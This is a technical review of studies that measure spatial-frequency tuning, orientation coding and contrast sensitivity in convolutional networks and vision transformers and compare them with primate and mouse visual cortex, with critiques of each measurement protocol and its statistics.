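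To measure bandwidth, Jang and Tong fitted a Gaussian to each curve on a logarithmic frequency axis, took its full width at half its height, and scaled that width relative to the peak frequency. These relative widths differ from bandwidths in octaves. For example, De Valois and colleagues describe a cell with a one-octave bandwidth for which the width divided by the peak frequency is 5/7, or 0.71.

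### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Kong and colleagues began by recording each layer's responses to about 3,000 photographs and measuring how quickly the variance in those responses fell from one principal component to the next. It fell more slowly in the networks than in mouse or macaque V1. Earlier work on mice had linked the later components to fine detail in the image, so the researchers expected to find many units tuned to high spatial frequencies.

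The researchers tested this in detail on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks of different depths. In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for the small change in pixel values that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. The researchers used the layer from each network whose responses best predicted recordings from macaque V1. That layer may be at different depths in the two versions of a network, so some of the difference in tuning could reflect depth.

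For the comparison with real cells, they read the numbers off a histogram published by De Valois and colleagues, which sorts 101 macaque cells into ten bins by preferred frequency. If an image spans 6.4 degrees, each of the ten tested frequencies falls into its own bin. The similarity score is

score = 1 − max |F(network) − F(macaque)|

where F is the cumulative share of units or cells up to a given bin, and the maximum is over the ten bins. Identical distributions score 1.

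| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 |

In the ordinary ResNet-50, the cumulative shares differed by about 24 percentage points at the bin with the largest gap. Adversarial training reduced this gap to about 18 points. In ResNet-18, it reduced the gap only slightly, from 23 points to 21.

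The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across 1,000 simulated electrode studies, each of which scored 150 units drawn at random, with replacement, from the layer. If the scores are roughly normal and the draws independent, a single simulated study would rank the two ResNet-18s the wrong way round about a third of the time, and the two ResNet-50s about one time in eight. The averages over 1,000 draws are far more precise, so the difference between these particular networks is real. However, the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs. Each row of the table compares one ordinary network with one adversarially trained network, and the score of a ResNet-18 retrained from a different random start might shift by more than 0.019.

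All four networks also remained quite unlike the macaque. The adversarially trained networks had more units near 3 cycles per degree, where macaque cells are common, but many units in both the ordinary and the adversarially trained versions peaked at 56 cycles per image, or 8.75 cycles per degree. Only four of the 101 macaque cells fell into that bin. Some network units in that bin may prefer even finer stripes, since 56 was the highest frequency tested. The score would not register the difference, because it depends on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. Moving a quarter of the units one bin too high changes the score as much as moving them nine bins too high.

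For a few units, Kong and colleagues also generated the image that activated each channel most strongly. The images contained fine detail for units with high preferred frequencies and were coarser for units with low ones. This agrees with the tuning curves, at least for the examples shown.

The researchers then extended the survey to 40 networks, 14 of which had some form of robust training. The similarity score correlated with accuracy on adversarially altered images (R = 0.544) and with how well the network predicted V1 responses (R = 0.663). When they used a different regression method to choose the layer, the correlations were 0.624 and 0.565, respectively. Several of the networks are versions of one architecture, so the 40 points are not fully independent. The two measurements in the second correlation are also related, because the researchers chose each layer for its ability to predict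 V1.

### Networks trained on blurred photographs

Jang and Tong changed the training images. They reasoned that the human eye often receives blurred input, from the edge of the visual field or from objects out of focus, while the photographs used to train networks are nearly all sharp. Networks might therefore come to depend too much on high frequencies. To test this, they trained three versions of each of eight architectures from scratch: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, three ResNets, and CORnet-S, whose layers feed back into themselves.

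- The standard version saw only sharp images.
- In the weak-blur version, 69.4 per cent of images were sharp and most of the rest had a Gaussian blur of one or two pixels. The researchers based these proportions on eye-tracking data from everyday tasks such as making a sandwich.
- In the strong-blur version, images had a blur of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability. The strongest blur cut the amplitude of everything above 6 cycles per image to less than half.

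The survey covered the convolutional layers of all 24 networks and reported means for each layer. Standard networks had the highest preferred frequencies, weak-blur networks intermediate ones and strong-blur networks the lowest. Blur training also broadened the tuning in most architectures, particularly in the middle layers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of one or two pairs of networks would provide, because the same ordering appeared across a range of architectures and followed the amount of blur.

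The bandwidth result needs more careful interpretation because the researchers divided each tuning curve's width by the unit's preferred frequency, which blur training had lowered. If a unit's preferred frequency halves while the curve's width at half height stays the same, its relative bandwidth doubles. The test frequencies were also sparse around the peaks of the strong-blur units.

Shape bias was one of two other properties that changed along with the tuning. The researchers measured it with 1,280 images that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a bottle covered in clock faces. Standard networks mostly named the texture. Weak-blur networks moved slightly towards shape in all 16 object categories. Strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60 per cent of the time, though people do so more often.

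The other was the match to brain recordings. When ten people viewed clear, high-pass and low-pass filtered objects in a scanner, both kinds of blur-trained network matched the pattern of activity better than standard ones, in early visual areas and in two areas that respond to objects. In single-cell recordings from macaques, strong-blur networks predicted V1 and V2 responses better than standard networks, while all three versions did about equally well for the higher areas V4 and IT. (The tests compare eight architectures at a time, without correction for the number of comparisons.)

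Since the architectures and the rest of the training were the same, these differences can reasonably be attributed to the blur. The tuning shift, the shape bias and the neural match are then three effects of one change, but this does not show that the tuning shift caused the other two. No network in the study had either the blurred training images or the tuning shift without the other. Blur removes texture from a photograph, so later layers might have learned to use outlines even if the tuning of earlier units had not changed.

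Jang and Tong believe the tuning shift is one key factor and suggest the broader bandwidth as another possible one. Some of their other results fit poorly with a simple account in which lower tuning produces all the other effects. Blur-trained networks had no advantage in matching early visual cortex responses to low-pass images, where low-frequency tuning might be expected to help. Training three vision transformers with blur raised their shape bias and tended to improve their match to human brain activity, but did not improve their predictions of single-cell responses in monkeys. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines whether a frequency bias makes networks more robust, using networks trained to favour chosen frequency bands.

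### How the protocol shapes the curve

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* uses a third protocol. It cites Jang and Tong's survey as a model for its measurements on networks trained to predict mouse V1 activity, but changes most of the details. Its images are 60 by 80 pixels, so the table gives frequencies in cycles per pixel.

| | Kong and colleagues | Jang and Tong | *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* |
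|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Gabor patch | Full-field grating | Full-field grating |
| Frequencies | 10, logarithmic steps | 25, linear steps | 8, logarithmic steps |
| Range (cycles per pixel) | 0.011 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| Orientations and phases | 10 and 10 | 15 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Position | Centre of the map | Mean over the map | Output has no map |
| Orientation | Averaged | Averaged | Preferred one held fixed |
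| Preferred frequency | Highest point | Highest point | Peak of a fitted curve |

**Range and spacing.** A unit with a single peak at 80 cycles per image would appear to peak at 80.64 in Jang and Tong's survey, the nearest frequency they tested, and at 56 in Kong's. A unit with a peak at 3 cycles would appear at 4.48 in Jang and Tong's survey and at 2.5 or 3.5 in Kong's. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* (2020), an earlier study of VGG-16, used six frequencies from 0.06 to 0.5 cycles per pixel. The lowest is about 13 cycles on a 224-pixel image, so any unit that prefers coarser stripes would be counted at 13.

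Linear spacing concentrates the measurements at high frequencies. Thirteen of Jang and Tong's 25 frequencies lie above 56 cycles, while the octave between 4.48 and 8.96 contains none. A unit with a bandwidth of 1.4 octaves centred on 60 cycles has 13 tested frequencies within its half-height points, but a unit with the same bandwidth centred on 6 cycles has two. Fitting a Gaussian requires estimating its height, centre and width, so the second unit's estimated width depends mostly on responses far from the peak. Only one tested frequency lies below 6 cycles, where most of the content of the most heavily blurred training images survived. The spacing therefore weakens the bandwidth estimates for the strong-blur networks. It doesn't undermine the finding that blur lowers preferred frequency, since any units that shifted below 4.48 cycles would only make the true shift larger.

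A layer's average preferred frequency also depends on whether it is computed on a linear or an octave scale. If one unit prefers 4.48 cycles and another 112, their arithmetic mean is about 58, whereas averaging in octaves gives 22.4. A few units with very high preferred frequencies can therefore raise a layer's arithmetic mean considerably.

Fitting a curve helps locate a peak between tested frequencies if enough frequencies are tested. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* fits a difference of two Gaussians, with seven parameters, to eight measured points. A function that flexible can pass close to almost any set of eight points, so a good fit is weak evidence that a unit has a smooth peak. The study accepts fits with an R² as low as 0.10 and describes its cutoffs as loose criteria for descriptive summaries.

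**The Gabor window.** A patch of fixed size contains many cycles at high frequencies and few at low ones. Kong's window is about 82 pixels wide at half its height. At 56 cycles per image that is room for about 20 cycles, and at 2.5 cycles per image it is less than one. The spread of frequencies in such a patch is the same in cycles whatever its nominal frequency:

spread = 224 / (2π × 35) ≈ 1.02 cycles per image (standard deviation)

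The half-height width is then 2.4 cycles. At a nominal 56 cycles, the patch covers 54.8 to 57.2, or 0.06 octaves. At a nominal 2.5 cycles, it covers 1.3 to 3.7, or 1.5 octaves, which is as wide as the tuning of a typical V1 cell. Kong's low-frequency measurements are therefore blurred along the frequency axis, unlike the high-frequency ones. The coarsest patches also change the overall brightness of the image. When a bright stripe sits at the centre of a 2.5-cycle patch, the bright and dark areas don't cancel, and the image gains a uniform component about a tenth as strong as the one at 2.5 cycles, which could affect a unit that responds to brightness.

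Full-field gratings avoid both problems but create an edge at the border of the image, where the stripes meet the zeros that most convolutional networks use as padding. The last convolutional maps in a ResNet are seven units across, so an average over one of these maps includes 24 border positions out of 49.

Averaging responses over orientation can change which spatial frequency a unit appears to prefer. Suppose a unit responds only to fine stripes at two of ten orientations, with a response of 1.0, and to coarse stripes at six of ten, with a response of 0.5. Its average response is 0.2 for fine stripes and 0.3 for coarse ones, so it counts as preferring coarse stripes, even though at its best orientation it responds twice as strongly to fine ones. Real filters usually show a milder version of this effect, because a filter of a given size is less selective for orientation when the stripes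 are coarse. For a linear Gabor filter with a round window and a bandwidth of 1.4 octaves, averaging over orientation lowers the measured peak frequency by about 8 per cent, a shift that sampling in half-octave steps would seldom reveal.

The spacing of orientations also has a small effect. Kong and colleagues describe ten orientations spaced evenly from 0 to 172.5 degrees. If that range includes both ends, neighbouring orientations are about 19 degrees apart, except for the first and last, which are only 7.5 degrees apart because orientation repeats every 180 degrees. In that case, stripes close to vertical count for more in the average.

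*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* first finds each unit's preferred orientation from responses averaged over phase and frequency, then measures the frequency curve at that orientation. This avoids the dilution, but the chosen orientation may not be the best one at the unit's preferred frequency. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* (2021), a study of a network trained on moving images, defines a unit's preference as the combination of direction, spatial frequency and temporal frequency, out of 1,600, that produces the largest response. This is the most direct definition, but it reveals little about the rest of the curve.

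Simply averaging a linear unit's responses over phase flattens its tuning curve. *IRIS* instead squares the responses at four phases, averages them and takes the square root, which for a linear unit gives a fixed fraction (about 0.71) of its peak response. However, it averages over image patches before squaring, so positive and negative responses at different positions may already have cancelled.

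A grating's frequency in cycles per degree depends on how many degrees the image is assumed to span. Kong and colleagues assumed 6.4 degrees, which makes a 56-cycle grating 8.75 cycles per degree. If they had assumed 10 degrees, the grating would have fallen into the next bin down, which holds nine cells, instead of the top bin, which holds four. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025) used Jang and Tong's strong-blur VGG-16 as a possible model of rat vision and treated the same 224 pixels as spanning about 96 degrees, which makes the same grating 0.58 cycles per degree. The 6.4-degree and 96-degree assumptions are both reasonable for the experiments they come from. Comparisons between networks with the same input size avoid the issue.

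In later layers, cycles per image may be the wrong measure. *Analysis of convolutional neural networks reveals the computational properties* (2023) examined units in a fully connected layer of networks that classify facial expressions, using images 198 and 99 pixels across. Some units kept the same preferred frequency in cycles per object at both sizes, while others shifted their preferred frequency with size. A grating has no size apart from its stripes, so a grating survey cannot distinguish the two kinds of unit.

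**Contrast.** Neither Kong and colleagues nor Jang and Tong varied contrast, so their curves do not show whether the preferred frequencies and bandwidths would hold for fainter stripes. A threshold alone can make bandwidth depend on contrast. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* measures responses at eight contrasts, but only at each unit's preferred orientation and frequency, after finding that frequency at full contrast. Testing whether preferred frequency changes with contrast would require frequency curves at two or more contrasts.

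**Strided layers.** Many networks save computation by applying a filter only at every second pixel or less often. If the first layer moves two pixels at a time, a 224-pixel-wide image gives a map 112 units wide, which can represent at most 56 cycles. An 84-cycle grating still drives the first layer's filters, which are applied to the full-resolution image, but their responses vary across the map as a pattern of 112 − 84 = 28 cycles. A unit in the next layer that is tuned to 28-cycle patterns in this map will therefore respond to gratings of both 28 and 84 cycles. Its tuning curve may have peaks at both frequencies or, depending on the first layer's filters, only at 84 cycles.

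ResNets halve the resolution in the first layer and again in the pooling that follows, so the resulting map can represent at most 28 cycles across the image. Nineteen of Jang and Tong's 25 frequencies and the top three of Kong's ten are above that limit and can alias to lower frequencies. The responses are real, and the same aliasing happens when the network processes a photograph. But a deep unit that prefers 84-cycle stripes may be unable to distinguish them from coarser ones, in which case it would be misleading to call it a detector of fine detail.

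*IRIS* deals with the aliasing by limiting how fine its gratings are. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into 14 patches per side, so a pattern that varies from patch to patch can have at most seven cycles across the image. The study's formula sets the finest grating at six cycles. Seven of Kong's ten frequencies are above seven cycles, so a survey that avoided this aliasing would leave out most of the range in which ordinary ResNets differed from the macaque.

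### Surveys since 2024

The networks in the two main grating surveys are all convolutional and were already old when the surveys appeared. AlexNet dates from 2012 and the ResNets from 2015. By 2026, vision transformers had become the usual choice for encoding images, and there is no particular reason to expect their units to have the same distribution of preferred frequencies. *IRIS*, published in August 2026, surveys transformers from several families and with several kinds of training, but it covers only orientation and leaves spatial frequency to future work. For each unit, it picks the frequency at which orientation selectivity is greatest, which need not be the frequency that produces the strongest response.

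*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (2026) used moving gratings to measure preferred frequencies in a network trained for temporal prediction rather than object naming. The average preferred frequency fell from the first group of units to the second, then rose in the third. In macaques, the average also falls from V1 to higher areas, but it continues to fall at the stage corresponding to the third group. A single layer chosen for its resemblance to V1 may therefore be a poor guide to later layers.

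*Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (2025) trained networks on degraded images first and full-quality images afterwards. The spatial-frequency content of the first layer's filters depended on the learning rate and on whether that rate fell during training. Jang and Tong used a single fixed learning rate, so the size of the shift they found with blur may be specific to that rate.

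The order of the training images also seems to matter. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) summarizes work in which training on blurred images and then sharp ones produced first-layer filters with lower preferred frequencies and gave the best face recognition across levels of blur. In earlier work on objects, however, Jang and Tong had found that networks trained in this order soon lost the ability to recognize blurred images once training switched to sharp ones, so their later study mixed blurred and sharp images throughout.

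Untrained networks are a useful control for any of these surveys, because architecture alone can produce some selectivity. *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* (2025) used a simple classifier to identify the frequency content of images from the last four layers of several networks. Its accuracy was 0.96 with trained weights and 0.94 with random ones for ResNet-18, but 0.94 and 0.30 for EfficientNet-B0. The classifier measures information in a whole layer rather than in single units, but the results suggest that the share of frequency selectivity due to training differs greatly between architectures. Kong's and Jang and Tong's comparisons between training methods do not depend on that share, but showing that classification teaches units to prefer fine stripes would also require the untrained network's tuning curves.

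## Does unit tuning predict what a network can do?

Grating surveys describe how a layer's units respond. Some studies also compare this tuning with a measure of function, such as how well a readout can detect a target or how closely a network's activity agrees with human judgements of image quality. These studies compare whole models, layers, channels within a layer, or groups of units. Few of them test what preferred spatial frequency itself predicts.

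### Digital twins of mouse visual cortex

The networks in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* are digital twins, models trained to reproduce the recorded activity of particular neurons so that experimenters can test stimuli on the model instead of the animal. The recordings came from V1 in three mice running freely in an arena. Each twin takes five video frames, reduces each frame to 108 numbers with an encoder, combines the frames in a recurrent layer of 512 units, and predicts the activity of every recorded neuron at the next time step. The researchers varied only the encoder, using eight convolutional architectures, and trained each from three random seeds.

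They treated the 108 encoder outputs as units. The average preferred spatial frequency was 0.126 ± 0.050 cycles per pixel, or about ten cycles across an image 80 pixels wide. If the image spans 120 degrees, this is 0.084 cycles per degree, which they describe as broadly compatible with published values for mouse V1.

To measure function, they froze the models and trained linear readouts on three tasks. The orientation readout used the encoder's output to sort gratings into eight bins. The other two used the recurrent layer, one to detect a briefly flashed Gabor patch in noise and the other to judge which way a field of dots was moving. The researchers then compared each architecture's tuning with its readout accuracy:

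| Tuning measure | Readout task | r | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast midpoint | Contrast detection | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Orientation selectivity | Motion direction | 0.64 | 0.006 |
| Orientation selectivity | Orientation | 0.31 | 0.053 |
| Phase sensitivity (F1/F0) | Motion direction | −0.51 | 0.056 |

The contrast midpoint is the contrast at which a unit's fitted response has made half of its total change.

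The researchers do not report a correlation for preferred spatial frequency. According to their appendix, they compared the models' tuning on orientation selectivity, phase modulation and contrast midpoint. None of the three tasks required judging spatial frequency either. In the orientation task, frequency varied at random between 0.02 and 0.18 cycles per pixel during training, so the readout had to learn to ignore it.

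The correlation for orientation may be weak because a readout can recover orientation from units that are only moderately selective. Suppose one unit's response varies with orientation θ as 1 + cos 2θ and another's as 1 + sin 2θ. Both units score 0.5 on the study's selectivity index, where 0 means a flat curve and values near 1 mean a response at a single orientation. Yet their responses together identify every orientation, and a linear readout could sort noiseless gratings into eight bins without error. Accuracy also depends on how the units' preferences differ and how much their responses change with frequency and phase, which an average selectivity score doesn't measure.

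The correlation for contrast is strong and positive, meaning that models with higher midpoints detected faint targets better. This is surprising because units with low midpoints get most of their response from faint gratings. The noisy background may drive these units close to their maximum before any target appears. Another possible reason is that the readout used the recurrent layer, one stage later than the units whose midpoints the researchers measured.

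### Similar predictions from different units

The researchers scored each twin by the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Scores ranged from 0.394 for ShuffleNet to 0.533 for SqueezeNet. Architectures with higher scores tended to have more accurate readouts, with correlations of 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion. But two architectures with nearly the same prediction score could have quite different readouts:

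| Encoder | Prediction score | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-block CNN | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |

AlexNet's readouts were better than RegNet's for contrast and motion but much worse for orientation. The distributions of unit tuning also differed between architectures, and the researchers conclude that a prediction score does not determine how a model represents an image internally.

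The tuning of a single output may partly be an accident of training, because outputs with different tuning can support the same predictions. Seven of the eight encoders end in a linear layer, and the recurrent layer begins by taking weighted sums of the 108 outputs. Suppose one output responds only to coarse stripes and another only to fine ones, each with a response of 1. Replacing the two outputs with their sum and difference, then adjusting the recurrent layer's weights to undo the change, would leave the model's predictions exactly the same. A new linear readout could also reach the same accuracy. But the tuning curves would change, since the sum responds equally to coarse and fine stripes, while the difference responds with 1 to coarse stripes and −1 to fine ones. Little in the training objective favours one version over the other.

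### What eight architectures can show

Each correlation rests on eight points, one per architecture. The three seeds show how much an architecture varies between training runs, but they don't add architectures. In a standard test with eight points, a correlation must exceed 0.71 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Of the four tuning correlations above, only the one for contrast midpoint does. The p-values for tuning look stronger because they come from a regression on all 24 models that allows for grouping by architecture. Such methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are few groups.

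Approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals for eight independent points run from 0.30 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.83, and from −0.50 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.31. The intervals overlap too much to establish that contrast midpoints predict contrast detection better than orientation selectivity predicts orientation readout.

The correlations also depend partly on one architecture, ShuffleNet, which had both the lowest prediction score and the least accurate contrast readout. When recalculated from the published averages without ShuffleNet, prediction's correlation with contrast detection falls from 0.88 to 0.71, and its correlation with orientation readout falls from 0.79 to 0.68.

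The architectures differ in depth, filter size and many other properties, any of which could affect both the tuning and the readouts. The researchers call these analyses "descriptive and associational rather than causal" and limit their conclusions to the family of models they tested. One clear pair of architectures is enough to show that similar prediction scores can go with different readouts, but eight architectures are too few to establish which tuning property matters for which task.

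### Channels chosen by their grating responses

In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2020) asked whether some channels in a layer are better than others for computing a perceptual loss. A perceptual loss measures how different two images are by comparing the activations they produce in a network trained to classify photographs. It agrees with human judgements of image quality better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The researchers used grating responses to predict which channels would be useful, and then tested the prediction.

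They first showed the networks concentric rings of varying fineness, which have no single orientation, and recorded each channel's mean activation a(f). Their frequency score is

frequency score = Σ CSF(f) · |da/df|

where CSF is the human contrast sensitivity function, which they describe as typically peaking between 6 and 8 cycles per degree. A channel scores highly if its activation changes steeply with frequency in the range where people are most sensitive. For orientation, they used striped gratings at the CSF's peak frequency and added up the squared differences between a channel's activation at each orientation and its maximum. They multiplied the two scores, ranked the channels in each layer by the product, and calculated the perceptual loss from the top or bottom channels alone.

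The main test used human ratings of photographs degraded by blur, noise and compression. In layers from AlexNet, VGG-16, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, the top-ranked channels matched the ratings more closely than the bottom-ranked ones. Small sets of top channels could do better than the whole layer. The top channels also did better in two further tests, in which people judged whether two images looked different or which of two images was closer to an original. On photographs with several kinds of distortion, the top 10 per cent of channels from one AlexNet layer outperformed LPIPS, a perceptual metric calibrated on human judgements, but LPIPS did better on the two kinds of judgement it had been trained on.

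This is better evidence than a correlation across eight models, because the researchers ranked the channels without using the ratings they later tried to predict. But the frequency score depends on the slope of the tuning curve, which is zero at the peak, so the ranking does not measure how closely a channel's preferred frequency matches the human CSF. A channel that prefers 7 cycles per degree gets no credit at that frequency, but one whose activation is rising or falling steeply there gets a lot.

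The ranking also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling a channel's activation doubles its frequency score and quadruples its orientation score, so their product rises eightfold. In a network with rectified units, doubling a channel's output and halving the weights that receive it would move the channel up the ranking without changing any of the network's classifications. Channels with large activations also have more influence on the perceptual loss, which squares the differences between activations. Some of the top channels' advantage could therefore come from response strength rather than tuning.

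When Tariq and colleagues reconstructed images from the selected channels, the highest-ranked channels carried edges and medium spatial frequencies, while the lowest-ranked carried more colour information. Blur, noise and compression disturb edges and texture, so leaving out colour channels may account for part of the result. The ranking multiplies frequency and orientation scores, so we can't attribute the result to spatial frequency alone.

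The researchers also weighted channels by their scores when training a network to enlarge photographs fourfold, which improved both the perceptual quality of the output and its similarity to the original. In all these experiments, the researchers chose what the channels were used for. A channel can be useful for judging image quality even if the original network does not rely on it to classify photographs.

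### Orientation and patch size in vision transformers

*IRIS* compares orientation coding with performance in vision transformers, mainly across the layers of each model. Its central measure, the representational similarity score (RSS), is the correlation, over all pairs of gratings, between the difference in a layer's activity and the difference in orientation. A high score means that gratings of similar orientation produce similar activity across the whole layer. The other three metrics measure how selective individual units are, how many are more selective than expected by chance, and how narrow their tuning is.

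Choosing the units is difficult because transformer layers pass information along a shared set of coordinates, called the residual stream, that can be rotated without changing the network's function if the surrounding weights change to match. The digital twins' encoders can be rotated in the same way. *IRIS* therefore relies mainly on a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express the activations as combinations of 2,048 features, with few active at a time.

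The researchers fine-tuned six models on nine visual tasks, keeping the layers before a chosen depth fixed and training the rest. Performance was best when training started at or near the depth where RSS had peaked before fine-tuning. Of nine candidate predictors, RSS, which measures the whole layer, tracked performance most closely. It did better than average unit selectivity, the share of selective units and tuning bandwidth, which are all based on the tuning of individual units.

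The comparison between frozen models is less convincing. Each model received a pooled score on nine tasks, where 0 meant the worst of the six models on every task and 1 meant the best on every task. DINOv3, which kept a high RSS well into its middle layers, scored 0.918, and AIMv2, whose RSS collapsed early, scored 0.227. But MAE scored only 0.362 even though its RSS kept rising to the last layer. The proposed rule is therefore that orientation coding should persist through some of the layers and then decline, and six models are a weak test of a rule that favors an intermediate value. The results also depend on the choice of tasks, since MAE was the worst of the six at classification and the best at estimating which way surfaces face.

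In *IRIS*, spatial frequency is only something to control for, but it could affect the results. RSS treats two gratings of the same orientation as though they should produce identical activity, so any difference due to frequency lowers the score. Suppose the difference in activity between two gratings is the sum of a part due to orientation and an unrelated part due to frequency. If the two parts have the same standard deviation across pairs, RSS is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the frequency part has twice the standard deviation, RSS is 1/√5, or about 0.45. A fall in RSS could therefore mean that a layer has begun to separate coarse stripes from fine ones, even if it has lost nothing about orientation. This is consistent with the study's readouts, which recovered orientation accurately in every layer, even those where RSS had declined.

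The range of frequencies is also narrow. The printed formula for the finest grating is 0.75 × P/2 cycles per image, with P described as the patch size. For images 224 pixels wide, the formula compares with the limit of the patch grid as follows:

| Patch size (pixels) | Patches per side | Grid limit (cycles per image) | Formula (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 16 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
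| 32 | 7 | 3.5 | 12 |

The grid limit falls as the patches get larger, but the formula's value rises. For the 32-pixel patches that one of the tested models uses, the finest grating would be far above the limit it is meant to stay within. If P is instead the number of patches per side, the formula always gives three-quarters of the grid limit, which is probably what the researchers intended.

The gratings are coarse, ranging from one to six cycles per image. This covers 2.6 of the 6.8 octaves between one cycle and the pixel limit of 112. The patch grid limits how a channel's output can vary from one patch to the next, but a transformer can still respond to finer stripes because all the pixels in a patch enter the network together, and a 16-pixel patch can hold up to eight cycles. A spatial-frequency survey of transformers would need to include these finer stripes, perhaps by recording the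 response at individual patches instead of averaging over them.

### Important units in VGG-16

*Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* first ranks units by their effect on classification, then measures their tuning. For each unit in VGG-16's penultimate layer, the researchers set its outgoing weights to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct class, averaged over 20 images that the network had classified correctly. The 100 units with the largest effects responded more strongly to fine Gabor patches, relative to coarse ones, than the 100 with the smallest effects (p < 0.0005).

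The ranking measures an effect on the network's output, which the other studies do not. However, the 20 images cover at most 20 of the network's 1,000 classes, so a unit that matters only for other classes would rank near the bottom. The researchers averaged the size of the change and ignored its direction, so a unit that made the correct answer less likely could count as important. Their "low" frequencies also exclude very coarse stripes. Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights removes its response to everything, so the experiment doesn't show that the top units are important because they respond to fine detail.

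### From a correlation to one unit's contribution

A correlation between models compares averages, so models with more selective units might have more accurate readouts even if the most selective units in each model contributed least. Measuring individual units avoids this problem, but a unit's usefulness also depends on what the other units do.

A unit with a flat tuning curve can still be essential for an accurate answer. Suppose one unit's response is s + n, where s is the amount of fine detail in an image and n is the image's overall brightness, and a second unit's response is n alone. The second unit's tuning curve would be flat in a survey with gratings of constant average brightness. But a later unit can recover s exactly by subtracting the second response from the first. If s and n vary independently and by equal amounts, the first unit alone accounts for only half the variance in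 s. Conversely, a sharply tuned unit may contribute little because several others carry the same signal.

Changing a property can even have the opposite effect from the one a correlation suggests. In the digital twins, models with better prediction scores spread their recurrent activity over more dimensions, which brought it closer to the pattern in mouse V1 (the correlation between eigenspectrum steepness and prediction score was −0.81). But according to *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, *Beyond single neurons* (Liscai, Luconi and colleagues, 2025) found that moving a twin's predicted responses towards V1's geometry required an extra training constraint and made the predictions less accurate. The two findings concern different stages of the models, so both can be true, but the correlation would have been a poor guide to the effect of the change.

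## Contrast sensitivity of whole networks

Some researchers test a whole network as a single observer instead of examining its units. They measure its contrast sensitivity function (CSF), the inverse of the lowest detectable contrast at each spatial frequency, and compare it with decades of human measurements. In the human experiment, a person presses a button when a grating becomes visible. A network trained to name objects has no output for reporting that a grating is visible, so the researchers have to add one. Published studies have reached different conclusions about whether networks have human-like CSFs, and differences in how they define detection may explain much of the disagreement.

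### Training a readout to detect gratings

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, tested networks with a forced choice between two images, as many human experiments do. The software package osculari is based on their method, and its *Quick start* gives a worked example. The example freezes the weights of a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs and collects activations from an early stage. From the activations for two images, a linear readout learns to pick the one with the higher contrast. The training images show random geometric shapes on a grey background, at contrasts between 0.04 and 1. After ten rounds of training on 1,000 pairs, the readout is right 88 per cent of the time.

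Only after this training are gratings introduced, with one image in each pair containing a grating and the other uniform grey. A staircase procedure adjusts the grating's contrast until the readout picks the right image about 75 per cent of the time, halfway between guessing and perfect performance. Sensitivity is the reciprocal of this threshold contrast, so a threshold of 0.02 gives a sensitivity of 50. The example repeats this at 11 frequencies from 1 to 112 cycles per image, then divides the whole curve by its maximum, which keeps the shape but discards the absolute sensitivity.

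There is a good reason to discard it. A person's answers near threshold vary from trial to trial, but a frozen network's do not. Something other than noise must therefore produce the threshold, and one candidate is a slight preference in the readout for one of the two positions. Suppose that the readout chooses the first image when its score is positive, and that two blank images give a score of s₀ instead of zero. A faint grating of contrast c adds kc to the score when it comes first and subtracts kc when it comes second, where k depends on the grating's frequency. The readout is right in both orders only if kc exceeds the size of s₀, so

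threshold = |s₀| / k

If s₀ is 0.1, a frequency with k = 5 has a threshold of 0.02 and a frequency with k = 2 has a threshold of 0.05. If another training run happened to end with s₀ at 0.05, sensitivity would double at every frequency, although nothing in the network had changed. The ratio of sensitivities between any two frequencies would stay the same.

The readout also depends on its training images, because it learns to rely on the units that indicated contrast in those images. Akbarinia and colleagues describe theirs as natural images, but the instructions for their code, on ecosyste.ms' *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, are to train on a dataset of binary shapes. In both cases, the readout isn't trained on gratings, so it doesn't learn to detect the test patterns themselves, but it's unclear how well it transfers to them.

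### Measuring distances between activations

The alternative is to record a layer's activations for a blank image and for a patterned one, and measure the distance between them. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) used the average absolute change across a layer's units. To turn distances into a CSF, the experimenter chooses a distance that counts as detection and finds the contrast that produces it at each frequency. In the layer that outputs class probabilities, a grating of frequency 75 at full contrast and one of frequency 12 at contrast 0.18 produced about the same distance. If that distance counts as detection, the sensitivity is 1 at the higher frequency and 5.6 at the lower one.

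The choice of criterion distance affects the curve's shape as well as its height. In the same study, faint gratings gave a band-pass curve, while in the later layers strong gratings gave nearly the same distance at every frequency. Human vision has a similar property called contrast constancy. People detect some frequencies much better than others, but gratings of equal contrast look about equally strong when they are well above threshold. A CSF measured at a large criterion distance could therefore be almost flat even if the same network had a clear peak for faint gratings.

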